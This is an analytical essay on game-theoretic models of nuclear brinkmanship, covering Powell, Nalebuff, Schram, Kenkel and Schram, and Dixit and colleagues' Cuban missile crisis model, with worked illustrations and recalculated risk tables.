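The economist John Harsanyi offered one standard defense in 1973, when he showed that small private differences in payoffs can produce the same pattern without anyone randomizing. On this reading, the one-twelfth of weak challengers that bluff are those that mind backing down slightly less than the rest. Bluffing looks random to the defender because it sees only the proportion.

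This defense works better for some results than for others. The less resolute state can win whenever resolve is private, even if neither state randomizes, because each acts on what it believes about its rival. In the one-step table, a state with 20 percent resolve refuses a 5 percent step if it thinks the rival has a 15 percent chance of quitting, while a state with 10 percent resolve takes the same step if it thinks the chance is 50 percent. The finding that resolute defenders meet more determined challengers is also fairly robust, since it comes from weak challengers staying away.

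The status-quo result is more fragile, because the chance of a challenge stays at exactly 31 percent only if the defender's payoffs are known. If defenders differed in how much they minded submitting, a challenge would have to be a stronger sign of determination to make more of them give in. That would require fewer bluffs, so challenges would become somewhat rarer. It therefore seems reasonable to accept Powell's warning that resolve does not predict the winner, but to put much less weight on the exact effect of changing a payoff.

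### Limited retaliation

Instead of making a threat that leaves something to chance, a state could make nuclear pressure credible by deliberately inflicting limited damage and threatening more if the other side does not give in. *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell 1989) models this strategy as another bargaining game with incomplete information. Powell argues in the book that the two strategies have the same logic, since both are attempts to find a use of force that is credible even though any use might escalate to mutual devastation.

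The one-step calculation has a close counterpart here that leaves out the chance of all-out war. This is also an illustration, not Powell's model. Suppose a limited strike will bring retaliation that does damage c to the attacker, whatever the rival then decides. An attacker that would otherwise submit should strike only if the rival will quit with probability at least c/(w + s). With w = 1 and s = 1, damage of 0.2 requires at least a 10 percent chance that the rival will quit, and damage of 1 requires at least 50 percent.

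Powell's equilibria suggest that states prefer smaller, less destructive options, but that having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Both can be true because, as the illustration shows, a less destructive strike is worth trying at worse odds. Powell also finds that counterforce options, which target the enemy's weapons, are desirable even when they cannot limit the total damage the enemy could do. Uncertainty may also strengthen deterrence significantly.

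### Trading military power against risk

In the standard brinkmanship models, which side has the stronger army makes almost no difference. In a 2015 article, Powell writes that the models largely assume this, and that the assumption fits poorly with crises in which leaders seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. Sending more forces improves a state's chance of winning if events stay under control, but also raises the risk that they get out of control.

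In the 2015 model, the challenger chooses how much power to use, which determines its chance of winning a conventional conflict. The defender then chooses how much risk of nuclear war goes with that power. The Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012) includes a summary of an earlier version. When both sides know whose resolve is greater, a more resolute challenger adds power until the gain from a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk. A less resolute challenger has to hold back, keeping the crisis stable enough that the defender cannot outbid it in a contest of resolve. Neither case involves brinkmanship. Uncertainty about resolve can lead to crises in which the challenger uses a great deal of power and both sides run a high risk.

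A simple example, whose functional form and numbers are not Powell's, shows how the trade-off between force and risk limits the force a challenger uses. Suppose a resolute challenger's payoff is 1 if it wins, 0 if it loses and −19 if there is nuclear war. If it uses enough force to win with probability p, the risk of nuclear war is 0.05p². Its best choice of p is about 51 percent, which carries a risk of 1.3 percent. If the trade-off is twice as sharp, so that the risk is 0.1p², it chooses a p of about 26 percent and the risk is 0.7 percent. The sharper trade-off lowers the risk in this example because the challenger uses so much less force.

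Powell uses this trade-off to formalize the stability-instability paradox, the idea that conditions which discourage major war between nuclear states can encourage smaller conflicts. In the model, a sharper trade-off makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. Challengers also use less power when resolve is more likely to favor the defender.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) takes up the same dilemma and argues that a challenger can sometimes coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success. One condition is that the challenger has a military option that can achieve its operational aim without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

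Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions the assumption that Powell's players can choose the risk directly. Schram notes in the appendix that the defender in Powell's 2015 model can raise the chance of nuclear war publicly and believably without changing the conventional balance. A real government might claim to have raised the risk without doing so. Troops are easier to see, but moving them changes the conventional balance. Schram's defender therefore chooses only its conventional strength, and the risk of nuclear war follows from how long the fighting is likely to last.

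Evenly matched armies fight longest in this model, so they run the greatest risk. With the values from one of Schram's illustrations, the chance of a war turning nuclear works out to about 9 percent when the defender has an even chance of winning conventionally, and about 3.5 percent when the defender's chance is 10 or 90 percent. Adding forces can therefore reduce the danger by ending the war sooner, whereas in Powell's model it always increases the danger.

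Schram argues that Powell's version can explain Indian restraint in the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan, but not the Soviet Union's rapid suppression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. A few cases aren't enough to choose between the models, especially when a government may have had other reasons for moving quickly. But they do give reason to doubt that restraint is always safer, since a smaller force may leave both sides exposed to the risk for longer.

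## Holding on while the risk grows: Nalebuff's neutrality result and later models

In Schram's model, a longer war is more dangerous, but each side chooses how strong an army to send. In other models, the danger grows for as long as the crisis lasts, and each side decides only when to quit. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side suffers losses or runs risks by holding on, and the last to give in wins. Nalebuff (1986) studied a nuclear crisis of this kind in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*. He found that the risk the two sides run in equilibrium does not depend on how fast the crisis becomes dangerous, a result he called the neutrality of escalation.

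### Measuring a crisis in risk instead of days

Let p(t) be the probability that disaster has happened by time t. Suppose one state would quit after three days and the other after five. The crisis ends on day three unless disaster comes first, so both states run a risk of p(3). Each state's payoff depends on who quits and whether disaster happens, but not on the date, so choosing a day to quit amounts to choosing a level of risk.

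A state that would quit when the total risk reaches 2.5 percent holds on for about two and a half days at 1 percent a day, and for half as long at 2 percent a day. Its opponent adjusts in the same way, so when the risk grows faster, the crisis is shorter but has the same winner and the same chance of disaster. Because "states care about risks, not time", as Powell puts it, neither state has a reason to choose a different level of daily risk.

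A measure that halves the daily danger of a crisis, such as better communication between navies, might therefore not make war less likely, because both sides would hold on for longer. But the longer wait offsets the lower danger only if both sides know the true daily rate. If they think the danger is 1 percent a day when it is 2 percent, they stay for two and a half days and run a total risk of 5 percent.

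### How long to hold on

Powell's 2003 article simplifies the contest by letting each state choose its risk directly, as a bid in an auction. If one state bids 4 percent and the other 7 percent, the second wins, but both run a risk of only 4 percent, because the crisis ends when the first state quits. A losing bidder in an ordinary auction pays nothing, but here the loser runs the same risk as the winner, so a state that is sure to lose should not bid at all.

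The best bid balances the chance of winning against the added danger. Suppose the risk has reached r without a disaster, and let h(r) be the rate at which the opponent quits per unit of added risk, given that it has not quit already. If the opponent quits, the state gains w + s compared with submitting. If disaster strikes, it loses d − s. Since the state has already survived to r, a small increase Δ in total risk means a chance of Δ/(1 − r) that disaster happens now. Holding on is therefore worthwhile while

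h(r)(w + s) > (d − s)/(1 − r)

Dividing by d − s puts this in terms of resolve, because (w + s)/(d − s) equals R/(1 − R):

h(r) · R/(1 − R) > 1/(1 − r)

At the start of a crisis, when r is zero, this is the earlier one-step condition applied to a very small step. The right-hand side grows with r, so the higher r is, the faster the opponent must be quitting to justify holding on.

The opponent's rate of quitting depends on its own resolve and beliefs, so the two bids must be solved together. Powell solves them for a case in which each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. The 1.5 percent in the table below is his figure, and the others are new calculations from the equations in his appendix.

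| Resolve | Quits when the risk reaches | Average risk actually run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 18% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

The last column is lower because the opponent often quits first. (A footnote in the article also gives 1.5 percent as the quitting point, but the equations give 2.5.) States with more than 50 percent resolve would even hold on past their resolve, because resolve measures the risk a state would accept at the outset for a sure victory, and danger it has already survived no longer affects its decision.

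For most states, though, the bids are far below resolve, which supports Powell's reply to Betts and Trachtenberg that brinkmanship does not require leaders who like taking risks. He also points out that Trachtenberg's own findings on the Cuban crisis fit the model. American officials thought war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviets.

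The danger is greatest when it is unclear which state is more resolute. By the same equations, the state with 10 percent resolve runs a risk of only about 0.4 percent if it is 90 percent sure that its opponent is less resolute, because the opponent usually quits early. If it is 90 percent sure that its opponent is more resolute, it gives up almost at once and runs a risk of about 0.06 percent.

### When speed does matter

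Neutrality fails if delay is costly in itself. Suppose each day of a crisis costs a state k, perhaps in lost trade or the expense of keeping a fleet at sea. The state should hold on only if (w + s) times the opponent's daily chance of quitting is greater than (d − s) times the daily risk, plus k. With w = 1, s = 1, d = 19 and no cost of delay, the required chance of quitting is always nine times the daily risk, so speed makes no difference. If k is 0.1, a daily risk of 1 percent requires a 14 percent chance of quitting, and a daily risk of 2 percent requires 23 percent. The required chance is now 14 times the daily risk in the slower crisis but only 11.5 times in the faster one, so states will accept more total risk in a fast crisis.

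Payoffs may also change over time. In 1962 the Soviets expected to finish installing their missiles by mid-November, so waiting favored them. Kennedy recognized this on October 22 when he said, "I don't think we're gonna be better off if they're just sitting there". Powell holds the payoffs constant because the game is much harder to solve otherwise.

The states in his model cannot change the rate of danger either. He suggests that a model in which they could might explain escalation dominance, the disputed idea that a state gains leverage from having the upper hand at a given level of fighting. A state with the upper hand would want to make the fighting safer, so that it could go on long enough to win.

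A government might also hold on to look tough in later disputes. Nalebuff studied this motive in a separate model, in which a government can take an action whose cost only it knows. In one equilibrium, governments with low costs act and gain a reputation for toughness. In another, nobody acts, because observers would see acting as a sign of weakness. Nalebuff ruled out the second equilibrium because it depends on an unreasonable belief. Only governments with fairly low costs could ever gain by acting, so observers have no good reason to see action as weakness. In a war of attrition, concern for reputation would give a government more to lose by submitting and so raise its resolve.

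Quitting may not end the dispute, though. Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* models an aggressor that can threaten war again after receiving a concession, so a steady stream of payments appeases it better than a lump sum. The aggressor's bargaining power increases greatly if it can take actions that lead to war with some probability. A state that expects further demands stands to lose more than the issue at hand if it submits.

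Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, look for results that hold in all such contests, whatever the order of moves or offers. They use "resolve" more narrowly, to mean how well a state would do in a war. If the actions that create risk lower every type's payoff by the same amount, more resolved types run at least as much risk of war as less resolved types, and do at least as well, in every equilibrium. The defender in the earlier example did worse after its resolve rose, but there the challenger could see the change and adjusted to it. Kenkel and Schram compare types that the opponent cannot tell apart, so the two results are compatible.

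The pattern can reverse when the actions themselves cost some types more than others. In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a mild action secures 40 percent of a disputed asset with a 5 percent risk of war, and a harsh one secures 75 percent with a 20 percent risk. Both actions cost the more resolved type less than they cost the less resolved type, but the difference is much larger for the mild action (0.1 versus 0.45) than for the harsh one (0.4 versus 0.5). The more resolved type therefore chooses the mild action, and the less resolved type chooses the harsh one, with its 20 percent risk of war. Kenkel and Schram have in mind cases like Western arms for Ukraine. The arms carry a risk of escalation, but Western governments send them for their effect on the battlefield, not to frighten Russia into quitting.

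### Missile defense

Nalebuff's neutrality result applies to changes in how fast the risk of disaster grows, but not to changes in how bad the disaster would be. Powell uses the 2003 model to study a missile defense that makes disaster less harmful. If the defense has effectiveness e, the expected loss from an attack falls from d to (1 − e)d, and the defended state acts as though its resolve were (w + s)/(w + (1 − e)d). It pushes harder in a crisis, and its opponent becomes more likely to back down.

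A nuclear attack may also become more likely. The next table applies Powell's equations to a United States with 10 percent resolve that is 90 percent sure its opponent has at least as much. (The figures are new calculations. They leave out the decisions about whether to intervene and resist, which come before the bidding in Powell's full model.)

| Effectiveness of the defense | Effective US resolve | Chance of an attack | Chance that a weapon gets through |
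| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 10% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 36% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 69% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 22% | 0.02% |

Without a defense, the United States is probably the less resolute side and gives up early. A fairly good defense makes the balance of resolve unclear, so the crisis lasts longer. The danger falls again only if the defense is nearly perfect, because the United States is then clearly the more resolute side. The system was reportedly required to be 95 percent effective, but former Defense Secretary William Perry expected 80 to 90 percent on the test range and much less in actual use.

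American leaders understand the risk and accept it because they win more often, not because they overrate their defense. Powell finds that the United States is better off on balance. The exact percentages depend on the distribution he chose for resolve, but the rise has a more general cause, since a state with less to fear from disaster will risk it more readily.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig made a related argument about offensive forces in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a war and can therefore run more risk. In data on 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, he found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to prevail. This fits the model's prediction about who wins, though 52 pairings are few, and several can come from the same crisis. The finding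 also does not measure the risk of disaster. In Powell's model, the same increase in resolve that brings more victories can make disaster more likely.

### The thirteen-day model

Dixit and colleagues apply the war of attrition to the Cuban missile crisis, with one step per day from October 16 to October 28, 1962. Each day, both governments choose whether to concede. If neither does, war follows with a probability that rises from 1 percent on the first day to 100 percent on the last, when American invasion plans would have gone ahead. Each side's payoff is 1 if it wins and -1 if it loses. Its payoff from war is between -10 and 0, with every value equally likely, and only that side knows it.

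Each day has a threshold, and a government concedes if its cost of war is above it. On the last day, each side has a 16 percent chance of conceding. Holding on is worth 0.16 − 0.84C to a government with a cost of war C. Conceding is worth −0.84, since a government that concedes loses nothing if the other side concedes too. The two are equal at C = 1.19, which is the last day's threshold. Dixit and colleagues work backward from that threshold to the first day.

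| Date | Risk of war that day if neither concedes | Concede if war costs more than | Risk of war that day if the crisis lasts that long | Published total so far | Recalculated total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| October 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 7% | 19% | 13% |
| October 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| October 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 30% | 46% | 16% |
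| October 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 46% | 53% | 16% |
| October 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 71% | 58% | 16% |

The model's best-known results are a risk of nearly 50 percent on Saturday, October 27, and nearly 60 percent over the whole crisis. According to the abstract of the 2019 version, the probability of nuclear war "got as high as 60%". The Saturday figure assumes that the crisis has lasted until that day, which rarely happens in the model because one side has usually conceded by then.

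The daily figures imply a total risk of 16 percent from the first day, not the 58 percent given. In the other 84 percent of cases, one side concedes. The total is the sum of each day's risk multiplied by the chance that the crisis lasts until that day, which is only about 0.5 percent for October 27. The published column matches a calculation that accounts for the chance of getting through the previous day but not the days before it. A figure near 60 percent is right only as of Saturday morning, when the remaining risk is 57 percent.

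Nalebuff's result offers a check on this. Replace the thirteen steps with a danger that rises smoothly, at any speed, and the stopping rule gives a total risk of

2(M − 1 − ln M)/(M − 1)²

where M is the highest possible cost of war. With M = 10 this is 16.5 percent, almost the same as the recalculated total. (Neither this formula nor the recalculation is in the paper.)

Dixit and colleagues stress that their daily risks are informed guesses, so the total does not independently measure the danger in 1962. The guesses directly affect the Saturday figure but matter much less for the total, which depends mostly on the payoffs. Dixit and colleagues report that their results change little for M from 5 to 20, but in the smooth version the total falls from 30 to 9 percent over that range.

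The model also fits events loosely. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret until October 22, so Khrushchev could not have conceded during the first six days. Yet about 69 percent of the crises in the model end in a concession during those days. On October 24, Kennedy estimated the chance of war at 20 percent, but the model uses that figure as the risk for that day alone if neither side concedes. The model's total risk from that day on is 35 percent.

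During the crisis, Ellsberg and his superiors put the risk much lower, at 1 percent or less, because they thought American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. The model is also consistent with that estimate. If the worst possible war is 200 times as bad as losing the dispute, instead of 10 times, the smooth version gives a total risk of 1 percent.
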